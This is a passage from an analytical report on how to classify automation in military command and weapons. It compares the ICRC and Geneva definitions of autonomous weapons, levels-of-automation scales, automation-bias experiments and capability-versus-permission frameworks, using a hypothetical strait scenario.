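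The Geneva chair's statement in effect adopts the narrow reading. This reading is more workable because people are widely assumed to set the target class for all these weapons, so a definition based on the inclusive reading would cover almost nothing. But the narrow reading treats very different amounts of choice as the same. The drone has hardly anything to decide if the only vehicle on those 20 kilometres is a launcher, but its software determines who dies if the shore road is full of lorries.

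The meaning of "select" has a legal consequence. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari reads the ICRC as saying that the operator of an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launch. Sari disagrees, because the duty concerns the actual object to be struck, and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. Part of the check must therefore take place after activation, when only the machine can do it.

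The ICRC maintains that machines may perform technical tasks but that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Its October paper states that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". This is consistent with the machine selecting targets if "the attack" means the whole mission rather than the individual strike. The distinction affects who has authority over an engagement. In decision D, an officer decided on the mission, but the drone exercises that authority over the launcher.

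### The strait decisions under both definitions

| Decision | ICRC definition | Geneva characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| A: assigning forces to the strait | Outside | Outside, if the software only moves forces |
| B: ranking forty targets | Outside, as decision support | Outside while staff choose; arguable if the list goes straight to weapons |
| C: dividing the search area | Outside, taken alone | Outside, taken alone; arguably part of a lethal system if the drones can also strike |
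| D: striking a launcher | Autonomous weapon | Lethal autonomous weapon |
| E: firing on an incoming missile | Autonomous weapon | Probably a lethal autonomous weapon, if the gun can kill |

The criticism that these definitions omit command is correct for software that sends two frigates to a strait. Such software selects no target and applies no force, whether it advises a commander or issues the order itself.

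C is outside the definitions for a different reason. Its drones are unarmed, so they are not weapons, and dividing up a search area is closer to navigation than to attack. If the twelve drones carried warheads, their search would be the first step towards a strike. The ICRC's 2016 wording would have counted it under "select", which then included searching. Under the Geneva text, all twelve could count as one combination "operating together". In both cases the search would matter because it leads to an attack, and the drones' ability to reassign one another would not affect the classification.

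The ICRC deals with the software in B separately. Its 2026 paper excludes computerised tools that aid human decisions and refers readers to a submission the ICRC made to the UN Secretary-General on military AI. In a 2024 report with the Geneva Academy, which Sari quotes, the ICRC defined decision-support systems as tools that assist people "at different levels in the chain of command". This definition covers the higher levels of command, but only for software that assists people. A program that ordered the frigates to move on its own would be neither a weapon nor a decision-support system under the ICRC's definitions.

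It is less certain whether the Geneva text covers B. SIPRI judged that an earlier draft would not cover AI decision support. The June 2026 draft still required "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon.

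The final text replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may check it and whichever weapon is nearest may fire, with the roles changing from hour to hour. Since the definition also depends on what a system can do, any part of such a network might count as a component of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to a strike. States might then have to give that part the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

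That reading would cover the ranking program in B if the program could send its pairings directly to the drones. It might even cover A if the software there directs the drones to attack launchers before radar stations. It would still exclude the frigate order, because the order plays no part in selecting or engaging a target.

Both definitions fail Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces, because both require a weapon. Both also fail Test 2. If an officer must approve both the drone's strike and the software's frigate order, the ICRC definition covers neither and so does not distinguish them. The Geneva text may still cover the drone if the drone can strike without approval, but it would do so because the drone is armed. It also has no grades for comparing one strike with the movement of a fleet. The ICRC's proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of operations come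 closer to measuring scope, but they apply to weapons and so cannot be used to classify a headquarters program.

### Whether a weapons definition should cover command

Defenders of these definitions can reply that a text written to regulate weapons need not describe command, and the law supports them. As Sari shows, states generally understand a weapon as something designed or intended to kill, injure or damage, and that status brings particular rules, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty of legal review. An order to move two frigates may be foolish and leave a convoy unprotected, but it applies no force, so it would make little sense to ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A treaty that covered software that gives such orders would need different rules, which would add to the disagreements among governments that could not agree to negotiate about weapons.

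Commanders also remain bound by the law of armed conflict whatever software they use. Those who plan or decide upon an attack have a duty to verify targets, so a staff officer who accepts B's list without reading it still has that duty, even though the program is not a weapon.

The reply therefore holds for the movement of forces, but it is weaker where command decisions set the conditions under which an autonomous weapon operates. The ICRC's legal safeguards depend on a person who activates the weapon after considering every strike it could make. That person's job includes choosing the class of target, the area and the hours of operation, and headquarters software could take over decisions of this kind.

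Suppose the software in A writes the target profile, chooses the stretch of shore and launches the drones, while the commander knows only that the strait is to stay open. The ICRC could fairly object that this use would already be unlawful, since nobody had assessed the possible strikes. But its definition would describe those drones in the same way as drones that an officer had instructed and launched. A lawyer would need a record of who set the target class, the area and the hours to tell the two cases apart, and neither definition requires one.

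## Ten levels and four stages of automation applied to military decisions

Engineers who study how people work with machines were grading automation decades before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons. They grade how much of a decision the machine makes and how much say the human keeps, so their schemes apply as easily to headquarters software as to drones. The best known are a ten-level scale from 1978 and a four-stage model from 2000 that builds on it.

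### The ten-level scale

The scale comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles in tasks such as searching for and recovering objects. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without such a robot. They also proposed "supervisory control", in which a human assigns tasks to machines and then monitors them.

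The original three-page table showed what the human and the computer each did at every level. Later writers usually reprint a condensed list, which is paraphrased here with the human's part added.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing one and acting on it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing one and acting on it |
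| 4 | Suggests a single option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Suggests an option and carries it out if the human approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts by itself after a limited time for a veto | Vetoing within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Learning whatever the computer reports |
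| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The scale makes finer distinctions than the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". Levels 2 to 5 all keep a human in the loop, but at level 2 the human sees every option, while at level 5 there may be only one proposal to accept or refuse. Level 6 corresponds to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards nobody can intervene in time, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the human finds out what the machine did. This difference could matter a good deal after a mistaken strike, because an officer who always receives a report can stop the next attack, while one at level 9 may never hear of the strike.

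Condensing the table changed level 6. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the common version it allows only a restricted time to do so. A gun that fires seconds after it detects a missile can fit the common version but hardly the 1978 wording.

The title of the original table also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". In undersea work, such a step might be closing a mechanical hand around a bolt. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers later applied the levels to all the activity of complex systems and teams, which is one of several objections to the idea of levels. In the strait example, "fire at this missile" is close to a single step, while "keep the strait open" involves dozens of steps, each of which could have its own level.

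### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

- Information acquisition is gathering data, as when a radar scans the strait.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean, as when software predicts a missile's path.
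- Decision and action selection is choosing what to do.
- Action implementation is doing it, for instance by releasing a weapon or transmitting an order.

Each stage can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four ratings, one for each stage. The ten-level scale fits the decision stage best because most of its wording concerns options and approval. The other stages often can't be rated more precisely than "low", "moderate" or "high".

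Researchers commonly group the stages in pairs. "Information automation" covers acquisition and analysis, and "decision automation" covers choosing and carrying out.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, use the example of THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high in acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low in implementation, so a human controls the execution of each specific action. On a single scale, THAAD might get the same middling grade as a system that left people to search the sky but fired by itself, even though their levels of automation across the four stages would be nearly opposite.

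### How designers choose a level

The four-stage model is also a design method. Its primary criteria are how automation affects its users' mental workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or erodes their skills. If B's software ranked all the targets, for example, the staff would have less to do that day, but after a year fewer of them might be able to rank targets themselves when the network failed.

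Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers could automate acquisition and analysis to a very high level without much harm to performance, particularly if the software was reliable. For decisions that involve lethal force or safety, they recommended a moderate level that leaves the final decision to a human. The 2007 article on command systems repeats this advice but makes an exception for cases where designers can guarantee that the decision software is completely reliable.

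The advice assumes that heavily automating analysis does not affect how the human decides, which may not hold at a busy headquarters. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people using targeting software called the Maven Smart System, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than two thousand support staff. If twenty people handle a similar flow of targets, each has far less time per target. Heavy automation of analysis can then weaken the human decision, even if the decision stage is still formally classified as moderately automated.

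### Profiles for the target list, the drone and the gun

| Stage | B: ranking forty targets | D: striking a launcher | E: firing on an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moderate | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Level 4 for each pairing | Level 7 or above | Level 6 |
| Carrying it out | Low | High | High |

The gun in E is the easiest to grade. Its radar detects the missile, its software assesses the threat, and it fires unless the sailor stops it. The only judgement call is whether the sailor has time to veto the shot, as level 6 assumes. If the missile arrives too quickly, level 7 describes the engagement better, even though the operator and equipment are the same.

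The drone in D could be at any level from 7 to 10, depending on what it reports afterwards. The word "select" is ambiguous, as Sari found, so one could also say that the officer made the choice and that the drone's autonomy lies in analysis. The table lists the choice as the drone's.

Rating B takes the most judgement because the strait example does not specify where the forty candidates come from. Automation of acquisition is low if analysts typed them in and high if the software found them in hours of drone footage, so "moderate" is a compromise that assumes some of each.

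The level of automation for choosing depends on the question the staff are asking. If they ask which weapon to use on a particular launcher, the software gives one answer, which is level 4. If they ask which launchers to strike today, it ranks all forty, which is nearer to level 2. If the software sent each approved pairing of weapon and launcher to the weapon crew by itself, the level would rise to 5, and the automation of implementation would no longer be low.

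The profile records what the software is allowed to do, so a headquarters that approves everything on the list without reading it gets the same four levels as one that reviews the list carefully.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

The case for keeping decision automation moderate rests largely on experiments with aids that sometimes make mistakes. In an early experiment from 1990, Crocoll and Coury had participants identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. The aid gave either status information about a target or a recommendation about its identity. Its errors harmed performance more when it gave recommendations.

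Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman extended this comparison in 2007 with a more realistic "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it, which is roughly what the software in B does forty times over. They worked with four kinds of aid:

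| Aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information automation | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with data such as the distance between them |
| Low decision automation | Every possible pairing, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The experimenters also varied reliability. The decision aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

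When the automation was right, it made participants' decisions more accurate. Recommendations helped more than information did, and recommending a single best choice helped most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions significantly faster, which is a large part of their appeal to armed forces.

When the automation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the information aid. This result is a problem for B. The ranking in a full list misled people even though every alternative was still on the screen.

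Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to the work left to the user. People who get only information still have to work out the value of each option, so they keep looking at the underlying data, while people who get a ranking may stop considering alternatives of their own.

The damage was greater with the 80 percent aid than with the 60 percent aid, presumably because people check less when errors are rare. Applied to B, an 80 percent program would get about eight of the forty pairings wrong, and a 60 percent program about sixteen. If the staff missed a quarter of the weaker program's errors, four bad pairings would go through. More would go through with the better program if the staff missed more than half of its eight errors. Rovira's results do not show that staff would miss that many, but they show why a reliability figure is a poor guide to how many errors will get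 past the people checking.

### Newer experiments on information and recommendations

A later experiment is more favourable to recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students at the University of Western Australia had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The relative importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and hazards along the route altered the figures.

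The Rovira study compared separate aids, whereas this one varied information and recommendations independently. One group saw no extra analysis, another saw the system's score for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system calculated the scores. Every student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The recommendation was right on 82.5 percent of missions.

Students chose the right vehicle 89 percent of the time with recommendations and 85 percent without them. Correct decisions took 16.1 seconds with recommendations and 17.4 seconds without. Contrary to what Gegoff and colleagues had expected, extra information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, but this interaction was not statistically significant.

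After each choice, students who had the extra information judged whether it was accurate. They were right slightly less often with recommendations (93 percent) than without them (94 percent). The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that people examine information less closely once they have been given an answer, but it was much smaller than the sharp fall that Rovira found.

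The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their main results measure different things. Overall accuracy with an aid is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong)

Here r is the aid's reliability. The 89 percent is such an average, and with r at 0.825 it mostly reflects the missions on which the aid was right. The Rovira finding concerns only the last term. Recommendations can raise the average while making people worse at handling the aid's errors.

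A student who always followed the recommendation would have scored 82.5 percent, so people and software together did better than either alone. That is a good argument for recommendations when all errors are about equally serious, as they were in this task, but a weaker one in targeting, where missing a launcher and striking a bus have very different consequences. The students also learned after every mission whether they had been right, while a targeting staff may wait days for that feedback or never get it.

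Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested future officers, whereas the other two experiments did not test soldiers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had up to ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey across nine countries.

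Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but a similar ratio. Cadets were also more responsive to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them.

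Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than the public to automation bias, meaning over-reliance on automated advice, and suggest that military education may be a reason. The switching rates alone are weak evidence for this, because the cadets had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The cadets' response to testing is more persuasive because that comparison is only among cadets.

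The experiment cannot show whether information is safer than a recommendation, because all the advice was a recommendation. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the staff in B see the software's ranking first, which probably makes independent judgement harder.

People can also err by rejecting automated output that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Because the error was in the human decision, a moderate level of decision automation would not have saved the airliner.

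### The size of the decision and the two tests

The four-stage model passes Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces. It applies to any decision, so it gives a full profile of the software that moves the frigates in A. This makes it more useful than the weapons definitions for classifying headquarters software.

The scheme fails Test 2 because it can give the same profile to very different decisions. Suppose the same officer must approve both the drone's strike and the software's frigate order. The drone searches the shore, recognises a launcher, proposes a strike and carries it out once the officer agrees. The headquarters software collects ship positions, works out where the strait is most exposed, drafts an order to move two frigates and sends it once the officer agrees. Both systems rate high for acquisition, analysis and implementation, and level 5 for choosing, although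 the strike destroys a vehicle and the order leaves a convoy with two fewer escorts.

C and D show the same problem in the original version of the example. The drones in C detect their losses, work out a new division of the search area, adopt it and fly to their new sectors. Their profile is about the same as that of the drone that strikes the launcher, although they decide only where to search.

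Each stage describes a kind of mental work, so choosing a target and choosing a campaign fall in the same stage. The profile does not record how many units a decision commits, how long it commits them, or the echelon of the human who approves it. More recent research has not filled this gap. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four features of decision aids that influence how much people depend on them, none of which is the size of the decision: reliability, the difficulty of the problem, transparency, and whether the aid only diagnoses a situation or also advises what to do.

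Scale does enter the model through the secondary criteria, since designers are supposed to consider the consequences of a wrong decision. They might reasonably let software reroute one drone without approval but require approval before it moves a squadron. These consequences are a reason for choosing a level, but they are not part of the profile. They also depend on factors other than scale, such as whether anyone can reverse the decision.

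A defender of the model could reply that A should not have a single profile, because the original scale was for single steps. If A were divided into steps, the commander might set the objective alone (level 1). The software might then offer three possible groupings of ships (level 3), propose which frigates should leave escort duty and send the order once it is approved (level 5), and reroute those frigates around bad weather without asking (level 7).

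This describes who decides what much better, mostly because it names the steps. The list would contain the same four numbers if the software set the objective at level 7 and the commander plotted the route by hand at level 1.

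## The human-factors dispute over levels of automation

The ten-level scale came out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers in that field have long argued about whether such scales are useful. Most accept that a level can describe who does what, but they disagree about whether it predicts how well the human and the machine will perform together. Some think designers should stop using levels altogether. The dispute matters to armed forces because a rule that an officer must approve every strike fixes a level, and people often defend such rules by saying they prevent mistakes.

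### The case against levels

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, object that levels treat joint work as a division of labour, in which a designer can move one task from the human to the machine without affecting the rest. Automating a task changes the other tasks and adds new ones. Once the software in decision B takes over the ranking, the staff have new work that the label "level 4" does not describe. They have to know which reports the software used, notice when it is working from old positions and warn the strike crews about changes.

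Automation may not save much effort. Bradshaw and colleagues cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people exploit any improvement to work faster or take on more. A headquarters that saves three hours a day on ranking targets may therefore process more of them instead of checking the same number more carefully. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists as myths the beliefs that automation reduces staffing, training and errors.

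Another objection is that levels do not form a consistent order. Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into self-sufficiency (what a machine can do without help) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal alone, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have been expensive. A machine with the opposite profile has more freedom than its abilities justify. A single scale cannot show which of the two machines is "more autonomous".

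Some industries have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. Several later dropped the hierarchy because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that fit no single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

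Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that more automation need not mean less control. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. A land mine is low on both. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene.

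In one version of B, the staff receive a finished list. In another, they can tell the program to give more weight to the danger to shipping, watch the order change and exclude any target near a village. The machine ranks all forty targets in both versions, but the staff have much more control in the second. Shneiderman's argument works best where people have time to adjust the program, and he accepts that some tasks need full computer control. The four-stage model already allows part of this combination of automation and human control, but Shneiderman objects that it still implies full automation is the goal.

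David Kaber, who had helped develop a later set of levels, took a middle position. Kaber's 2018 article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, with replies from other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's article noted complaints that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question. Kaber was also concerned that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, but wanted to repair levels rather than discard them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber proposes more detailed levels that describe how people respond to each one, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that 65 years of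 imprecise predictions suggest that the concept is faulty and that more detail will not fix it.

### The defence

Much of this criticism does not remove a basic design choice. The designer of the software in B must still decide whether it displays data, ranks targets or sends orders to weapon crews, and that decision has consequences whatever terms the designer uses. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that researchers can answer some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the theory and elaborating others. His version combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later stage.

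Mica Endsley replied, in Kaber's summary, that levels are useful but cover only part of the design problem. Endsley's wider model also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation. It addresses what *From Here to Autonomy* calls the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is happening and are less likely to be able to take over when they must.

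Endsley also assigns levels to individual functions rather than whole systems, which addresses part of the critics' objection. A chart in Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists functions such as object recognition, guidance, targeting and assignments, and the designer picks a level for each. In the strait, the drone's strike would come under targeting and the frigate order presumably under assignments. The two would then have different names, but the chart does not show whether one is a larger decision than the other.

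Some experiments support the defenders by showing that the choice of level affects performance. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions and was working normally, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared a manual targeting task with two automated versions. In the partial version, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which gives a performance reason, in addition to the ethical one, for leaving weapon release to the pilot.

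Sheridan, who co-created the ten-level scale, gives the defenders limited support. In a reply to Kaber quoted by EE World, Sheridan said that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the 1978 paper was never intended to guide design.

### The trade-off in 18 experiments

The defenders' main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from manual upwards, then calculated a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between degree of automation and each outcome. A tau of 1 means the outcome rose at every step, −1 that it fell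 at every step, and 0 that there was no consistent trend.

The average correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed and people had to do the task by hand. For situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, it was −0.29. Workload fell as automation increased, but less consistently. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

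The harmful effects were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. The software in B crosses this boundary as soon as it ranks the targets instead of just displaying them. Rovira's targeting simulation and the 1990 air-defence experiment found the same thing, but both were among the 18 studies, so they don't independently confirm it.

A tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The ranking also cannot order every pair of systems. THAAD, for example, has no clear rank against a system that fires by itself but automates little of the analysis. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

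### Tests with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. They considered those four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear operators and found little sign of the trade-off. The figures in this table are values of tau, and a dash marks a comparison that gives no value.

| Participants | Performance while automation worked | Performance after it failed | Situation awareness |
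|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

The table is better evidence against the promised benefits of automation than against its costs. Performance improved only for the pilots, but only the controllers' results cover what happened after the automation failed.

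Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack model directly with nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, tested the plant's pressure relief system using procedure software that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness. The researchers concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

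Wickens and colleagues made five objections, the most important being that the valve failed while the software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as wrong advice or a sudden shutdown, and good software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The 2018 comparison apparently lists the same experiment under performance while the automation worked, which fits this reading. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not separately measure routine performance.

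Their other objections concern measurement and sample size. The test of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings mattered, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings little weight. The study also had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a real difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion.

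Both sets of results could be correct, because more automation could make people worse at handling software failures but better at handling problems that arise while the software is working. The meta-analysis covers software failures, and the nuclear experiment covers a problem that arose while the software was working. In the strait, a program that labels a bus as a launcher has failed, while a launcher that drives away after the program has ranked it correctly is closer to the problem in the nuclear experiment.

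The participants also differed. Students with a few hours of practice have little except the software to rely on, while a licensed operator knows how the plant should behave and works in a crew. Many of the laboratory experiments also gave people several tasks at once, so they could turn to other tasks when the automation took over. A crew running one plant may have less reason to shift its attention.

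Settling the question would take an experiment in which professionals use several degrees of automation, the software sometimes fails, and researchers measure performance before and after the failure. Until then, the trade-off is reasonably well supported for simple tasks and uncertain for expert work. A targeting staff's work has features of both. The staff are trained, but they may be handling many targets under time pressure, and the errors that matter most are the software's own, so the laboratory warning is hard to dismiss for B.

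### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops the distinction that Bradshaw and colleagues drew in 2013 and applies it to AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions towards a goal. It rates each agent once for what it is technically able to do and once for what its owner allows it to do. Most of the researchers work at an ExxonMobil technology company, where the framework is meant to guide decisions about which agents to approve.

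| Level | What the agent is able to do | The human's task at the matching permission level | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return results when called | Carry out the work, calling the agent as needed | A local task |
| 2 | Help people decide | Give instructions and act on the advice | Decision support |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | Supervise | A workflow |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Set goals and constraints | A system |
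| 5 | Run entire operations | Set policies | An organisation |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable, considering who would be accountable and whether anyone could undo a mistake. An agent that changes a company's source code may qualify for level 3 because a programmer can restore the old version, but one that sends commands to a chemical process may not. Zheng and colleagues also describe a data-engineering agent whose owner deliberately held it to a lower permission than its high capability rating allowed.

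Rating capability and permission separately would clear up some of the confusion about weapons. The Altius drone, for example, would rate higher for capability than for permission. The Geneva characterisation depends on capability. An officer sets permission through orders and can change it in a minute without touching the hardware.

The framework passes Test 1 because it was designed for software and doesn't require a weapon. It fails Test 2 even though it has a column for scope, because scope rises together with the agent's independence. If an officer must approve both the drone's strike and the software's frigate order, both fit permission level 3, despite the difference in what they commit.

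Other recent proposals also separate properties that a single scale combines. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2025 framework by Feng, McDonald and Zhang grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent, separate from its ability to learn and its pursuit of goals, for example.

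In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, adapted an eight-level NASA scale to military teams and applied it to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one interface based on "task delegation" (level 4) and another based on "goal delegation" (level 6), in a scenario that grew more urgent in three steps. Neither level was clearly better throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, in which the boats gather and interpret information at level 6 but propose actions at level 4, and two more experts evaluated it.

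The experts preferred different levels for different steps of a decision, which agrees with the four-stage model and with the airlines' experience. But there were only four experts, and a preference for an interface is not evidence that people perform better with it. The level names are a useful change because they show whether the human hands over a task, a goal or a whole mission. They still don't show whether the mission belongs to one boat or a fleet.

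### Levels in law and procurement

A level of automation can serve as a legal category even if it predicts performance badly, because legal judgments often depend on who had to approve an action and whether they did. For example, an engineer can build a system to follow the rule "The weapon fires only after an officer approves the target", and an investigator can check the system's records to see whether the rule was followed. The rule identifies the person who had to decide, whether or not that person catches more errors than the software would.

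The rule is not evidence that the officer's approval makes the weapon safer. A human crew also approved the Patriot's shot at the Tornado. A law that treats approval as proof of safety would depend on a claim about performance that researchers have been unable to settle. It could also leave an officer responsible for errors that nobody in that position could have detected.

In another 2018 paper, Kaber reserves "autonomous" for agents that can, among other things, set their own goals, and calls "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. Under that definition, the Phalanx and nearly every other existing weapon are merely automated. Schraagen replies in *Bounded Autonomy* that such a strict definition leaves regulators with almost nothing to regulate, although the weapons are just as lethal. The Pentagon's looser definition is more useful because it covers weapons that armed forces already have.

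Buyers need a more precise specification than a level number. In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of levels. Van Tuijn and colleagues classify level 4 for the Dutch boats as "in the loop", but at that level the boat carries out its own proposal if the human does not choose within a set time. Under the usual definition, that is a human on the loop. A navy that ordered boats with "a human in the loop" could therefore receive boats that act when the operator has not responded.

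A contract could avoid this problem by naming the function, the action that needs approval, the time allowed and what happens if nobody answers. It could also specify who may change those settings after delivery. For B, it might allow the program to rank targets but bar it from sending a pairing to a weapon crew until a named officer approves it, with no timeout.

Evidence about performance has to come from a separate test. The buyer could give trained staff a list of forty pairings with eight deliberate errors, at the pace they would face in the strait, and count how many they catch. If they miss six, the program still meets the contract's rule on approval, but the navy has good reason not to use it that way.

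## Three separate dimensions: human control, machine complexity and the decision automated

People call a machine "autonomous" because nobody is controlling it, because it is sophisticated, or because it does a particular job by itself. Rating autonomy with a single number mixes these meanings. *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (Scharre, 2014) separated them into three dimensions. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) then used the dimensions to compare weapons already in service. One dimension, the type of decision a machine makes, could in principle include decisions about where forces go.

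### The three dimensions

- The human-machine relationship is whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.
- Complexity is how sophisticated the machine is, from a mechanical switch to software that learns.
- The type of decision is the task the machine performs, such as steering, choosing a target or detonating.

Scharre and Horowitz call the first dimension a "command-and-control relationship", but they mean a person's control over a machine, not how many forces the machine directs.

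Engineers often classify machines by complexity as automatic, automated or autonomous. "Automatic" machines respond mechanically, like a tripwire. "Automated" ones follow more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody could predict by reading the code. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these categories.

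Most of the machines in this table are their own examples:

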